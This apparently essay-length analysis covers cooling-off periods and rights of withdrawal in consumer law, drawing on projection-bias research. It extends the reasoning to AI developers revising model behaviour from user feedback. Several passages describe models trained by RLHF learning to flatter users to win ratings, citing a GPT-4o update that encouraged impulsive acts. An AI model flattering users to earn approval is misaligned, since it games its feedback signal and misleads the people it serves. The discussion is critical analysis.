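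The case for a cooling-off period requires evidence that people in a hot state do not correct enough for its effect on their decisions. A hot state is a passing emotional or bodily condition, such as anger or excitement. Excitement need not mislead anyone, since a person could enjoy the sunshine, know that it affects their view of the convertible, and correct for it.

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin reviewed this evidence in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) and named the error projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. People usually know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. For example, a diner who orders while hungry knows the hunger will pass but still orders too much.

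The clearest experiment in their review is by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery in a week's time. The researchers approached some workers right after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and varied whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. Workers chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as Mars bars and crisps. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

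| State when choosing | Will be hungry at delivery | Will be full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Both groups made some allowance for how hungry they would be later. Hungry workers were less likely to choose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full, but 42% still chose one, compared with 26% of those who were full when they chose. Full workers made the opposite error and underestimated how much they would want a chocolate bar when hungry.

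Loewenstein and colleagues express the error in a formula. Let u(c, s) be the satisfaction that a person gets from consuming c in state s. The person is now in state s′ and wants to predict it. Their prediction ũ is a mixture of the truth and the present:

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

The number α ranges from 0, where the person predicts perfectly, to 1, where they assume that they will always feel as they do now. The snack figures give a rough estimate of α, although they measure choices rather than satisfaction. Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full ended up 31% of the way from the correct answer (26%) to their present taste (78%). Full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry ended up 42% of the way in the other direction, from 78% to 26%.

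The same formula gives the convertible buyer's $3,000 error. The first buyer in the example will keep the car for 1,000 days and value it at $20 on an average day, so it is worth $20,000, or $2,000 less than the price. On a warm Saturday it feels worth $30 a day. With α at 0.3, the buyer adds 30% of the extra $10 to the predicted value of each of the 1,000 days, and so overestimates the car's value by $3,000. In the paper's model of durable goods, the error is always α times the number of days the product lasts times the gap between today's value and the average day's. Because the error grows with the life of the product, a passing mood can cause a larger error in buying a car than in buying an ice cream.

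On a cold day, the same person undervalues the car and leaves without it. These errors would balance out if everyone visited a showroom only once, but most people can come back and buy the car they wrongly declined, whereas someone who wrongly buys it is stuck with it. If one visit in ten finds the buyer in a mood strong enough to cause a bad purchase, the chance of at least one such visit in 20 is 88%. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias leads people to buy too many durable goods overall. A cooling-off law addresses this imbalance by making a purchase easier to take back.

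Experience seems to teach people surprisingly little. Louis Giordano and colleagues asked heroin users at a clinic, who know craving well, to choose between money and an extra dose of a heroin substitute five days later. Patients asked just before their dose that day valued the future dose at almost twice as much as those asked just after it. In a trading experiment by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, people bidding for an object learned over five rounds how much its owners wanted for it. When the researchers replaced it with another object of similar value, the bidders started too low again, because they had learned the first object's price but not that owners grow attached to their things.

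People make rules for themselves, such as never buying a car on the first visit to a dealer. Loewenstein and colleagues see these rules as a sign that people partly know about the bias, and they accept that the rules may limit the damage. A cooling-off law offers the same protection to people who have no such rule or forget it in the showroom.

### Evidence from real purchases

Experiments with snacks and coffee mugs are weak support for a law, so economists looked for the bias in ordinary sales. Weather is useful for this because it changes how people feel about some products but barely changes the products' long-run value.

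Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, examined orders of cold-weather items. A customer who orders a winter coat by catalog can't wear it that day, and the temperature that day is a poor guide to the rest of the winter. If customers nevertheless order because they are cold at that moment, some should regret it when the coat arrives, and coats ordered on colder days should be returned more often. In the data, a 30°F drop in temperature on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%, which would increase 1,000 returns per 10,000 orders to about 1,040.

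This is good evidence that passing states affect purchases, since the customers themselves reversed the decision, but the effect is small for a large change in temperature. Returns understate regret, because some people keep a coat they don't want to avoid a trip to the post office. Even so, it would be hard to justify a cooling-off law by the weather alone. A salesman in a customer's living room, by contrast, works on one person for an hour and chooses his words to produce the state he needs, so his influence could easily be many times that of cold weather.

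Car sales show the same pattern on a much larger scale. *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* (Busse et al., 2012) analyzed more than 40 million vehicle transactions and four million home purchases. It found that the choice of a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car depended heavily on the weather at the time of purchase, in a way that standard economic theory can't explain. Someone who buys a four-wheel drive on a snowy day will keep it through several summers. Similarly, a swimming pool and central air conditioning added more to the price of a house when the contract dated from the summer, even though the buyers would also own them in winter.

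The weather may affect purchases by drawing attention to a product's feature, even when buyers don't mispredict their future tastes. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that people bought more air conditioners on hot days and fewer clothes dryers on hot, windy ones, while the weather made no difference to sales of appliances that are equally useful in any weather. On hotter days, air conditioner buyers also searched less before choosing, and the extra purchases were of less efficient models. The study attributes these results to memory and attention, with heat bringing the benefits of cooling to mind and crowding out other considerations, such as the electricity bill.

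A wait could help under either explanation, as long as the weather changes before it ends. But with air conditioners, a wait can also do more harm than good. Someone who orders one in a heat wave has good reason to want it at once, and a mandatory week's wait would leave them without it when it is most useful. In the terms of Camerer and colleagues, both ε and μ − μ′ are large, and the harm to people who are choosing well is no longer small.

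### Less to gain from agitating the buyer

A cooling-off period may also discourage high-pressure selling. Camerer and colleagues argued that sellers have less reason to agitate buyers who can cancel, because a seller doesn't profit from a buyer's excitement if the buyer calms down and cancels. Sovern found an early version of this argument in the 1971 hearings, where Senator Frank Moss told the FTC that if a purchase had to make as much sense after reflection as it did during the pitch, "there will be no purpose served by a high-pressure tactic".

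Loewenstein and colleagues describe several ways sellers profit from a buyer's mood, including sales hype, enticing displays, music and one-click shopping. They add that a business can profit for a year from a moment's enthusiasm by selling a membership instead of a single visit. In a study of three New England health clubs by Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, members with a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit, although they could have paid $10 per visit without a membership. DellaVigna and Malmendier attribute this to members' overconfidence in their self-control. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that some members also expected their first-day enthusiasm to last. The difference matters for a cooling-off rule because enthusiasm may fade within days, but overconfidence can last for years.

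A right to cancel deters high-pressure selling because cancelled sales cost the seller money. A hard pitch might bring a door-to-door seller four more sales per hundred visits, at a profit of $100 each. Without a right to cancel, the pitch earns an extra $400. If three of the four buyers cancel and each return costs the seller $40, the pitch loses $20, and a sensible seller drops it. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that such a seller would even try to put buyers in an average mood, since a calm customer is less likely to return the goods.

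If only one of the four cancels, though, the hard pitch still earns $260. The rule therefore deters hard selling only if buyers actually cancel, and few do. Honest sellers might still benefit. Senator Warren Magnuson argued in 1968 that some customers would be more willing to buy from a reputable door-to-door seller if they knew they could get out of a bad deal.

### The same argument for AI revisions

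No one appears to have published a proposal to apply cooling-off law to AI behavior revisions. Camerer, Loewenstein and their co-authors wrote about people's own choices, and the argument below extends their reasoning to decisions they did not discuss.

A convertible buyer predicts their own future taste, but with AI feedback the developer makes the prediction. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button may be entirely right that the answer pleased them. The developer treats that click as evidence that people will value the same behavior for months. The user has expressed a momentary preference, meaning what a person wants at the time of reacting, but the developer needs to know the reflective preference, which is what people endorse after time, information and thought. If the developer substitutes the momentary preference for the reflective one, it makes the same error as the hungry office worker,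 on behalf of everyone who uses the model.

Unlike the office worker, a developer can average many reactions, so the private moods of users who slept badly or had good news largely cancel out. If such moods typically shift a rating by one point, the average of 10,000 independent ratings will be off by about a hundredth of a point. But averaging does not remove a mood that the users share. If flattering answers lift every rating by half a point, the average also rises by half a point, however many people take part. The danger is therefore hot states that many users enter together, which have at least two sources: a protest that spreads online and the model itself.

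The model is the more troubling source, because a product that can please its users can produce the approval it is scored on. Sunny weather can help sell a convertible, but the car can't change the weather. The encyclopedia salesman could influence a buyer's mood, as he did when he told a widow that her children were exceptionally bright, and a chatbot can do the same in every conversation. This doesn't require any intent to deceive, since RLHF will tend to produce praise if praise earns high ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 fits this description well.

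Testing many revisions makes it more likely that a developer will release one because of a passing reaction, just as repeated visits to a showroom make an impulse purchase more likely. A developer may try out many candidates and release whichever gets the warmest reception. If 20 candidates are no better than the current model, and each has a one-in-ten chance of delighting its testers for some passing reason, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. The developer will then release a version chosen partly for its novelty. Testing the winner again some weeks later would catch many of these cases, since users have no particular reason to stay delighted with a version that is no better.

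Users' anger can mislead a developer just as easily. People often overestimate how long a loss will hurt. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which people who weren't patients predicted that life on permanent dialysis would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Losing a favorite chatbot matters far less, but some of the users who demanded GPT-4o back in August 2025 may have similarly misjudged how they would feel by October. OpenAI gave in within about a day, so it never found out how much of the anger would have faded on its own.

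The same review describes an exception that fits AI fairly well. People expect to get used to noise, but in some studies it irritates them more over time. A model's verbal habits, such as compliments or teasers at the end of an answer, may do the same. Waiting would therefore let developers see which reactions fade and which grow, rather than simply teach them to ignore complaints.

The model of Camerer and colleagues can also be used to estimate when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a good revision is worth 100 points to users over six months in service, so that a two-week wait loses about 8 points. Suppose a bad revision would do users 20 points of harm, but its early reception adds 30 to its apparent value. The developer sees a gain of 10 and releases it. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if at least two revisions in seven (about 29%) are mistakes of this kind, which is a much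 stricter condition than one car buyer in 41. AI models are in service only briefly, so two weeks is a large part of the time in which a revision can do good. If the bad revision would do 100 points of harm, and early enthusiasm were strong enough to hide it, the threshold would fall to about 7%.

Waiting makes most sense for changes to a model's tone or personality, because delaying a friendlier manner by two weeks does little harm and first impressions of such changes are the least reliable. It makes much less sense for corrections to wrong medical answers, where delay does much more harm and the judgment doesn't depend on anyone's mood.

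Deterrence could work better for AI than it has for door-to-door sales. Suppose a developer counted only judgments given at least two weeks after an answer when training a model or deciding whether to release it. Training would then not reinforce answers that pleased users at first but later looked foolish, and the staff who design the training would gain nothing from producing more of them. Consumer law relies on buyers to find the cancellation form, fill it in and post it by the deadline. A developer could instead ask a random sample of users what they now think of the answers they received, and their responses would count even if nobody else complained.

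After a door-to-door sale, the salesman leaves and the buyer can cool off alone. But a chatbot's user may talk to it again the next morning and be flattered again, so their judgment may be no cooler two weeks later. To get the distance that the salesman's departure gives a buyer, users would need to give their later judgment outside the conversation, preferably after trying the advice or showing it to someone else.

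## The case for reversal instead of delay

A person who orders shoes online faces no salesman, yet has the same European right of withdrawal as a doorstep buyer, so a need to calm down can't be the whole reason for this right. Another explanation is that the online buyer lacks information that can be gained only by handling the shoes. On this view, the withdrawal period gives the buyer time to try the product, and a rule that postponed delivery would defeat the purpose.

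### Two reasons for one right

The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011) gives both explanations in recital 37. Distance buyers should have a right of withdrawal because they cannot see the goods before they agree to buy, and for the same reason they may test and inspect what arrives. Off-premises buyers should have it "because of the potential surprise element and/or psychological pressure".

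The word "potential" matters because the European Commission's 2008 proposal had asserted, without that qualification, that off-premises buyers are under psychological pressure even if they invited the trader. Eidenmüller, in *Why Withdrawal Rights?* (2011), called this untenable as a generalization. He thought customers find it harder to break off negotiations in a shop than elsewhere, which is the opposite of what witnesses told the FTC in 1971. He accepted the pressure argument for unannounced visits and sales excursions, but not for every sale outside a shop.

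For distance sales, he relied on economists' distinction between three kinds of goods. Buyers can judge search goods, such as loose fruit, by looking at them. They can judge experience goods, such as a restaurant dinner, only by consuming them. With credence goods, such as a lawyer's advice, they often can't judge the quality even afterward. Selling at a distance turns many search goods into experience goods, because a shopper who could have tried on a coat in a store sees only a picture of it online. A right of withdrawal helps with experience goods but does little for credence goods, because after two weeks the client knows hardly any more about the quality of the lawyer's advice.

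Return rates are consistent with this account. In a 2010 survey of 385 German retailers that Eidenmüller cites, customers withdrew from 28.5% of distance purchases of shoes and clothing, but from only 12.8% of gift purchases. One would expect such a gap if many buyers were using their right of withdrawal to check whether items fit.

The informational explanation also implies that the contract should take effect before the cooling-off period ends. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Right of Withdrawal*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, a distance contract is provisionally effective during that period because the buyer could not otherwise examine the goods.

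Of Rekaiti and Van den Bergh's three economic reasons for cooling-off periods, only the seller's better information favors reversal over delay, and only in some cases. Irrational behavior may pass with time, whether or not the product has arrived. The seller's temporary monopoly ends once the buyer can shop around. Sovern records that David Cashdan of the Consumer Federation of America told the FTC in 1971 that a homeowner facing a salesman had no chance to compare values, but a few days' wait before delivery would have provided one. A delay also gives the buyer time to learn a competitor's price, but to find out how well a vacuum cleaner works on their stairs, the buyer has to try it there.

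Delay is not clearly better than reversal, even when the problem is a passing mood. *Model-based Evaluation of Cooling-Off Policies* (Michel and Stenzel, 2018) compared a mandatory cooling-off period with a return policy for buyers with projection bias and found neither generally superior.

### What a returned jacket costs

When buyers try goods and return them, sellers lose money, because an opened jacket sells for less than a new one. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Ben-Shahar and Posner, 2011) presents an economic model of the trade-off between what buyers gain by learning about the goods and what sellers lose as the goods depreciate. The paper points out that American law rarely grants a right to withdraw, yet merchants there often promise one in their contracts.

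An invented example shows why a merchant might offer a right of return. A web shop pays €70 for a jacket and charges €100. The jacket is worth €140 to a customer it suits and €20 to one it doesn't. It suits half of them, but nobody can tell from the photograph whether it will suit them. Without a right of return, the jacket's expected value to a customer is €80, which is less than the price, so nobody orders.

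Now suppose that customers can return the jacket for a full refund if they pay €5 in postage. Half of them keep it and gain €40, and the other half lose €5, so the average customer gains €17.50. The shop earns €30 on each jacket kept. If it can resell a returned jacket for €50, it loses €20 on each return, which leaves an average profit of €5 per order. The total gain is €22.50 per order. The shop could instead refuse returns and cut the price to €75, but the total gain would be only €10.

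The result depends on the resale value. If a returned jacket resells for only €15, the total gain from a sale with returns is €5, half that of the cheaper sale without returns, and the shop must charge at least €125 to cover its costs. The two arrangements produce equal gains at a resale value of €25, which is what the jacket is worth to a disappointed customer plus the postage. A return makes sense when the item's value to the seller, minus the cost of sending it back, is higher than its value to the buyer who doesn't want it. This is usually not true of a made-to-measure suit, which European law exempts.

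A full refund also encourages wasteful returns. A customer who values a jacket at €80 will return it for a €100 refund, even though the shop will get only €50 for it. *Regulating Product Return Policies* (Becher, Feess and Sarel, 2018) describes the financial costs and environmental harm of returns as substantial, and notes that regulators typically stop firms from charging high return fees. Some customers also abuse the right to return goods, and German retailers have reported customers who buy wedding dresses, wear them to a single event and send them back. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* (Hoeppner, 2014) identifies this moral hazard as the main drawback of cooling-off periods.

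### Who should pay for the right

In a competitive market, all customers pay for returns through higher prices, including those who never return anything. Eidenmüller cites a finding that 10% of customers account for 40% of withdrawals. He therefore objects to a compulsory right of withdrawal in distance sales, where the buyer can think calmly at home and lacks only information.

Ben-Shahar and Posner defend the right to withdraw at least as a default rule, which applies unless the parties agree otherwise. They see an early form of this right in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 American case about a software license that the buyer could read only after the purchase. The court enforced the license partly because the buyer could have returned the software after reading the terms.

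Eidenmüller thinks a default right of withdrawal would leave the choice with the wrong party, because many sellers would remove the right in their standard terms. He would require sellers to offer two contracts at checkout, one with a right of withdrawal at a slightly higher price and one without. The price difference would work as an insurance premium against disappointment. He expects competition to keep it small, and cites a German retailer that gave customers €3 off their next purchase if they kept the last one.

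Buyers might underestimate the risk and decline insurance they need. Eidenmüller replies that people tend to overestimate small probabilities, and that bad purchases are rare. This reply fits poorly with the retailers' survey, which found a return rate of more than one in four. His better reply is that people buy cheap goods online often enough to learn from their mistakes.

He wants the right to cancel to be compulsory for doorstep sales. If it were optional, a seller who can pressure someone into buying a vacuum cleaner could also pressure them into taking the cheaper contract without the right. He criticizes Ben-Shahar and Posner for missing this because they concentrate on buyers who are unsure how much they value a product.

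### Learning a model by using it

A new version of a chatbot is largely an experience good. Users have to try it on their own work to find out whether it is too wordy, too slow or too cold. A developer could describe the changes in advance, as franchise sellers must describe the business to buyers. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that disclosure documents and compulsory advice have dealt with franchise buyers' original problems better than cooling-off periods have. But disclosure works only if the seller can describe the product, and OpenAI could not fully describe its August 2024 update to GPT-4o.

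Delaying the new version for two weeks would not supply this information either, unless somebody used it in the meantime. The informational argument therefore favors a reversal period for AI, in which the developer makes the change at once and keeps the earlier version available for, say, 30 days. A translator might find that the new version keeps addressing her clients' German customers too informally. She could go back to the old version for letters and use the new one for everything else, without delaying the revision for anyone. OpenAI gave paying users something similar when it restored GPT-4o in August 2025, but only after a protest.

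European Union law already has a rule of this kind for digital services in general. Under Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), a trader that supplies a service over time may change it beyond what is needed to meet the standard required by the contract and the law. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the trader must tell the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. If the change harms the consumer's access to or use of the service in more than a minor way, the consumer may end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

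The consumer loses this right to leave if the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no additional cost and that version remains in conformity. The article gives the trader a reason to keep the old version but does not require it to. A chatbot subscription seems to count as a service supplied over time. It is much less clear whether a colder personality is more than a minor harm, and a right to cancel does little for someone who wanted to keep the model.

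Users learn more about a model's style than its accuracy during a trial. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can tell whether the answer was polite, but may never learn whether it was right. In that respect the model is a credence good, so a user's choice between two versions is weak evidence of which is better. Flattery makes the problem worse, because users who enjoy compliments may choose the version that flatters them more.

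Relying on reversal also exposes every user to the new version from the first day. A shopper who returns a jacket loses only the postage, but a model's users can suffer harm that reversal doesn't repair. Responses from the April 2025 GPT-4o update encouraged some people to act impulsively, and restoring the old model could not undo what they had already done. For revisions that could cause this kind of harm, testing on a small group before general release is more valuable than being able to reverse them easily.

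### What keeping the old version takes

The developer first has to be able to identify the old version. A name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to different models over time. Even a dated version, like those OpenAI offers through its API, may not preserve the behavior people see in an app, because the answers also depend on the system prompt, the time allowed for reasoning, the memory feature, the search tools and any automatic switching between models. A fixed version identifier would have to cover all of these settings, and the developer would have to record it with every rating to show which version users were reacting to.

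Running two versions costs less than twice as much as running one, because a person who uses the old version is not using the new one at that moment. A developer typically runs many copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. Suppose the two versions need equally powerful hardware, 1,000 copies meet the total demand, and 5% of use stays with the old version. The developer then needs 950 copies of the new version and 50 of the old. If the old version needs another 20 copies in reserve for busy hours, the hardware bill rises by 2%.

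The first days are harder to plan because nobody knows how many users will go back to the old version. If 30% do so during a protest, the developer needs 300 copies of that version. The developer can move machines from one version to the other, but some users will have to wait while it does. If it reserves 300 copies in advance and those users don't switch back, it will have idle capacity, like a hotel after a cancellation, although it can reassign the machines more easily than a hotel can fill a room.

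Engineers must also check that the old version still works whenever the app changes, and this costs about the same for a thousand users as for a million. If upkeep costs $200,000 a month, 100,000 users could cover it for $2 each, but 5,000 users would have to pay $40 each. Eidenmüller's insurance premium would therefore rise as people left the old version, which is a good reason to end the period eventually. In Europe, a developer that charged for the old version would also lose the protection of Article 19, and dissatisfied subscribers could still end their contracts.

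Safety fixes can't be optional, because if a revision stops a model from helping people make weapons, those who want such help will be the first to switch back. The law on digital services treats fixes of this type differently from matters of taste. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) distinguishes updates that bring a service into conformity or keep it there from changes the trader makes at its own discretion. Only discretionary changes fall under Article 19, and a trader that keeps the old version available must still keep it in conformity.

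By analogy, an AI developer would have to apply safety fixes to both versions. That is fairly easy if the fix is a filter that screens requests before they reach either model. If the fault lies in the model's training, the developer has to either withdraw the old version early or retrain it, which may change the behavior its users wanted to keep. Developers could abuse this exception by calling any unpopular revision a safety fix. A developer that ends the period early should at least have to name the harm and explain why it could not fix the old version.

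Easy reversal might also make developers careless. Eidenmüller warned that a right to withdraw from every contract would destroy consumers' incentive to think before they buy. A developer that can always restore the old version may likewise test the new one less. But developers can already roll back a model whenever they like. Letting users do it too would give developers another reason to avoid careless releases, since anyone could see customers leaving the new version.

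### When users go back out of habit

Some users would return to the old version because they were used to it. They know how to phrase their requests and which mistakes to expect, and the new version may seem worse until they have adjusted. A developer that treated every return as a considered judgment of the new version would make too few changes.

Eidenmüller notes that people tend to value a thing more once they own it and to suppress doubts about a purchase, so some shoppers keep goods they should send back. Shoppers become attached to the new purchase, whereas chatbot users are attached by habit to the old version. But users who do nothing will get the new version, and some who would prefer the old one will never look for it in a menu. The share who go back could therefore be higher or lower than the share who prefer the old version.

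Eidenmüller suggests asking buyers at checkout to tick one of two boxes, with neither ticked in advance. A developer could reduce the effect of the menu by having users choose between the old and new versions in the same way, after a week with the new one.

The developer can best answer the objection about habit by asking users to choose again. Suppose 10,000 users switch back to the old version in the first week. Four weeks later, the developer asks them to try the new version for several days and then make a second choice. If 6,000 now stay with it, their first choice probably reflected habit or a bad first impression. The other 4,000 have rejected it twice, the second time after a longer trial. A web shop rarely gets this evidence, because a customer who returns a jacket doesn't usually order the same one again a month later.

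Habit affects the second choice too, since these users spent the intervening weeks with the old version. The developer could test for this by offering both versions, unnamed and in random order, to new customers who had used neither. If the new customers preferred the old version about as often as these users did, habit would be a poor explanation for the returns.

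## The case against a waiting period

A developer that asks users to choose again between two versions after four weeks treats the second choice as the better guide. Consumer law makes the same assumption when it lets a buyer cancel a contract days after signing it. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009) reject this assumption. They argue that lawmakers do not know enough to improve people's choices by those people's own standards, even if the psychological findings about hot states are correct.

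One objection to cooling-off laws draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners could not run an economy well because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people. The drafters of a cooling-off law also need scattered knowledge, because they have to know which of a person's two conflicting preferences is the true one, how far the other departs from it, and how quickly the gap closes.

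### Which preference is the true one

When someone wants a product while excited and rejects it when calm, the conflict doesn't show which choice was the mistake. Food, for example, gives more pleasure to a hungry person. George Loewenstein's work on projection bias supports cooling-off periods, but Rizzo and Whitman quote him as accepting that people would choose badly if they ignored such states. The snack experiment avoids this problem because the office workers knew when they would eat, so the choices of people already in the state they would be in then are a natural benchmark. There is no such benchmark for a vacuum cleaner, because its owner will use it for years in different moods.

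Later regret doesn't prove that a purchase was a mistake, because guilt is a hot state too. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan found that guilt about an indulgence fades as people look back from further away in time, while regret over missed pleasures grows and eventually outweighs it. A short cooling-off period can therefore give buyers enough time to feel guilty but end before the guilt fades. Suppose a retired couple buys $1,500 of dance lessons at a hotel presentation, feels guilty about the money and cancels on the third day. Five years later they may wish they had learned to dance.

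A choice made after calming down may be less informed than one made in the moment. The psychologist Daniel Read observed that a dieter who gives in to a tiramisu may be weak-willed, or may only then have realized how good it looks. The same can happen with AI feedback. A woman who asks a chatbot about her father's illness and gets a condescending answer can judge its wording best right then. If she no longer objects two weeks later, she may have forgotten the wording, and the chatbot will take the same tone with the next person.

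Asking people what they want doesn't solve the problem either. Rizzo and Whitman point out that saying "I want to save more" requires no sacrifice, whereas saving does. A user may say in a developer's survey that she prefers honest criticism, because that answer sounds sensible, and keep using the version that flatters her. Her answer might be her reflective preference or a wish she wouldn't give up anything to satisfy.

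Rizzo and Whitman cite a study of gifts by the economist Joel Waldfogel as evidence that outsiders choose worse than people choose for themselves. People got between 10% and 18% more value per dollar from things they had bought themselves than from presents. Friends, siblings and parents all chose worse than the recipient, though partners and possibly grandparents did not. Rizzo and Whitman infer that lawmakers, who know far less about anyone's tastes, would do even worse. This is weak evidence against a right to cancel, which still lets buyers choose for themselves, but stronger evidence against letting a developer pick one AI personality for hundreds of millions of strangers.

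### How large the mistake is and how long it lasts

Small errors in measuring a bias can lead to large errors in policy. Rizzo and Whitman give an example from Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's model of taxes on unhealthy food. In the model, the best tax is 5.15% if half the population gives future consequences 1% too little weight, and 63.71% if that half gives them 10% too little. A government that assumed the larger bias when the smaller one was true would set the tax about twelve times too high.

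The length of a cooling-off period is just as hard to set. Suppose two people each pay $400 for a vacuum cleaner that is worth $300 to them, and both overvalue it by $200 when they sign. The first buyer's overvaluation halves every day, so after three days the machine seems worth $325 and she cancels. The second buyer's halves every five days, so after three days the machine still seems worth $432 and he keeps it. With a 14-day period he would cancel too, but sellers would have to wait longer to be sure of every sale, and they would pass some of that cost on to buyers.

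No type of purchase is inherently emotional. One person buys a car in a rush of excitement and another after months of research, and a general rule has to cover both. Lawmakers therefore need to know how common each kind of buyer is, which Rizzo and Whitman call "knowledge no one has". Some buyers also have their own defenses against impulse, such as counting to ten or leaving their credit cards at home, and need a shorter wait or none.

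No waiting period is long enough if a person's fear comes from thinking about the decision, as it may with decisions about death or disease. The fear returns whenever the person considers the question again. Users who dread losing a companion chatbot could react the same way each time its developer raised the subject.

A reversal period can make people less content. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert argue that someone who buys a sweater from a shop that refuses returns has a strong motive to make the best of it, while someone who can return it keeps wondering whether to. By the same reasoning, users who could return to an old model for 30 days might spend the month comparing the two instead of getting used to the new one. Developers should count this as a drawback of keeping the old version, though it is a poor reason to deny people a choice.

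These arguments show that nobody can find the ideal waiting period, but some waiting period may still be better than none. Under asymmetric paternalism, a rough estimate is enough when people who are choosing well lose only $50 in bus fares, but not when they lose much more by waiting. If a two-week wait is worthwhile only when at least 29% of revisions are mistakes, a developer that puts the share somewhere between 10% and 50% can't tell whether to wait. Unlike legislators, though, it can find out by recording how its past revisions turned out.

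### The freedom to choose badly

Wright and Ginsburg (2012) argue in *Behavioral Law and Economics* that people benefit from being free to make important decisions for themselves, and so to get them wrong. A law could take away this benefit even if it corrected people's mistakes perfectly. Wright and Ginsburg object that asymmetric paternalism makes no commitment to autonomy.

A right to cancel interferes very little with this freedom, because a buyer who wants to keep a foolish purchase can do so. The buyer does lose the power to make a binding promise, perhaps in return for a lower price. A mandatory delay interferes more, since it also stops someone who has thought for months from acting today. For this reason, *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2026) argues that waiting periods are not asymmetrically paternalistic. But the standard allows a small burden on people who are choosing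 well, so a short delay can still meet it, and a reversal period doesn't delay anyone.

The argument from liberty is much weaker for AI revisions. When a company makes the mistake of releasing a flattering model, other people bear most of the harm, and respect for individual autonomy doesn't entitle the company to impose it on them.

### How people use the power to impose a wait

Supporters might hope that waiting periods would make stricter rules unnecessary. Grossmann, an economist at the University of Melbourne, tested this idea in November 2023 by asking 2,702 people in the United States to make rules for someone else.

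The other person would play a game with 25 boxes. Each box they opened earned $20, but one contained a "curveball" that would wipe out all their winnings. The rule-makers said how many boxes the player should open and how many they expected the average player to open. They then set a limit of anywhere from zero to 25 boxes. Grossmann applied the decisions of four randomly chosen rule-makers to real players.

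He divided the rule-makers into four groups, which differed in when the player would decide. One group faced a mandatory delay, another faced a reversal period, and a fourth could choose whether to impose a one-day wait.

| When the player decides | Rule-makers | Average limit (boxes) | Boxes they expected the average player to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 639 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| One day later | 717 | 17.7 | 11.1 |
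| At once, with a chance to revise one day later | 656 | 17.3 | 10.9 |
| At once or one day later, as the rule-maker chooses | 690 | 17.7 | 11.6 |

Rule-makers expected players to be about one box more cautious after a day's thought, but did not relax the limit in response. The limits with and without the delay were so close that Grossmann could rule out an effect as small as about 1.5 boxes. The fourth group gave their forecasts before learning that they could impose a wait, so that power can't explain the gap between their forecast of 11.6 and the first group's 12.2, which could be due to chance.

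In the fourth group, 38.7% imposed the wait. They set almost the same limits as members who let the player decide at once (17.8 and 17.6 boxes). The option of a wait therefore led to more intervention. In this group, 78.0% imposed a limit, a wait or both, while 67.9% of the first group imposed a limit. Grossmann concludes that people add waiting periods to stricter rules instead of using them as a substitute.

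The game also shows how easily rule-makers can mistake a difference in taste for an error. A player who opens 10 boxes has a 60% chance of keeping $200, or $120 on average. The average peaks at $124.80 with 12 or 13 boxes. Rule-makers who expected players to decide at once predicted that they would open about 12, close to the most profitable number, yet the rule-makers' own recommendation averaged 9.6. Most of them thought the average player would open too many boxes. Opening 20 is a poor bet, but whether to open 10 or 12 depends on how much a person minds risk. Rizzo and Whitman warn that policymakers who don't know people's preferences will tend to substitute their own. Grossmann's rule-makers were more restrained, setting limits that averaged nearly eight boxes above their recommendations.

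The experiment measured what rule-makers do and believe, so it doesn't show whether players choose better after a day. Grossmann also cautions that the game calls for cool calculation, so the results may not apply to emotional decisions such as buying a gun. Rule-makers gave up nothing by combining a limit with a wait, which may have encouraged them to use both. Still, the results give little reason to expect a waiting period for AI revisions to replace tighter restrictions on what developers may change.

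### A sale and a revision compared

The objections so far apply to cooling-off periods in general, but another is specific to AI revisions. In a sale, the buyer makes the decision, can reverse it, and bears most of the loss if it was wrong. In an AI revision, these roles are split among different people.

| | Door-to-door sale | AI behavior revision |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The buyer | The developer, after many users have reacted |
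| Who may reverse the decision? | The buyer | The developer, and individual users only if it keeps the old version available |
| Who bears the loss if the decision is bad? | Mostly the buyer | Users, including those who never reacted, and third parties |
| Who applied the pressure? | The seller | Users who protest, or the model when it wins approval by flattery |

A buyer who calms down during a cooling-off period can cancel the purchase, but a user who calms down has no effect on an AI's behavior unless the developer finds out. A mandatory delay would therefore help only if the developer collected new ratings from users before deciding whether to revise the behavior.

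Even new ratings can mislead, because the people who give them may not be the same people who gave the first ones. Suppose 1,000 users try a revision and 600 dislike it. If 200 of those 600 cancel their subscriptions during the wait, the developer will find 400 users in favor and 400 against. Disapproval has fallen from 60% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. The developer can correct for this by surveying all of the original 1,000, including those who left. A waiting rule must therefore require such a survey, but the comparison with consumer cooling-off rules still holds.

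The right to cancel matters to a buyer because the contract would otherwise bind them. A developer that has revised its model can usually change it back within hours, so a right to reverse its own decision would add nothing. A waiting period would instead prevent the developer from acting at once. The right to cancel fails as a legal model for such a rule because legislators created it to give the weaker party an option, while a waiting period would place a duty on the stronger one.

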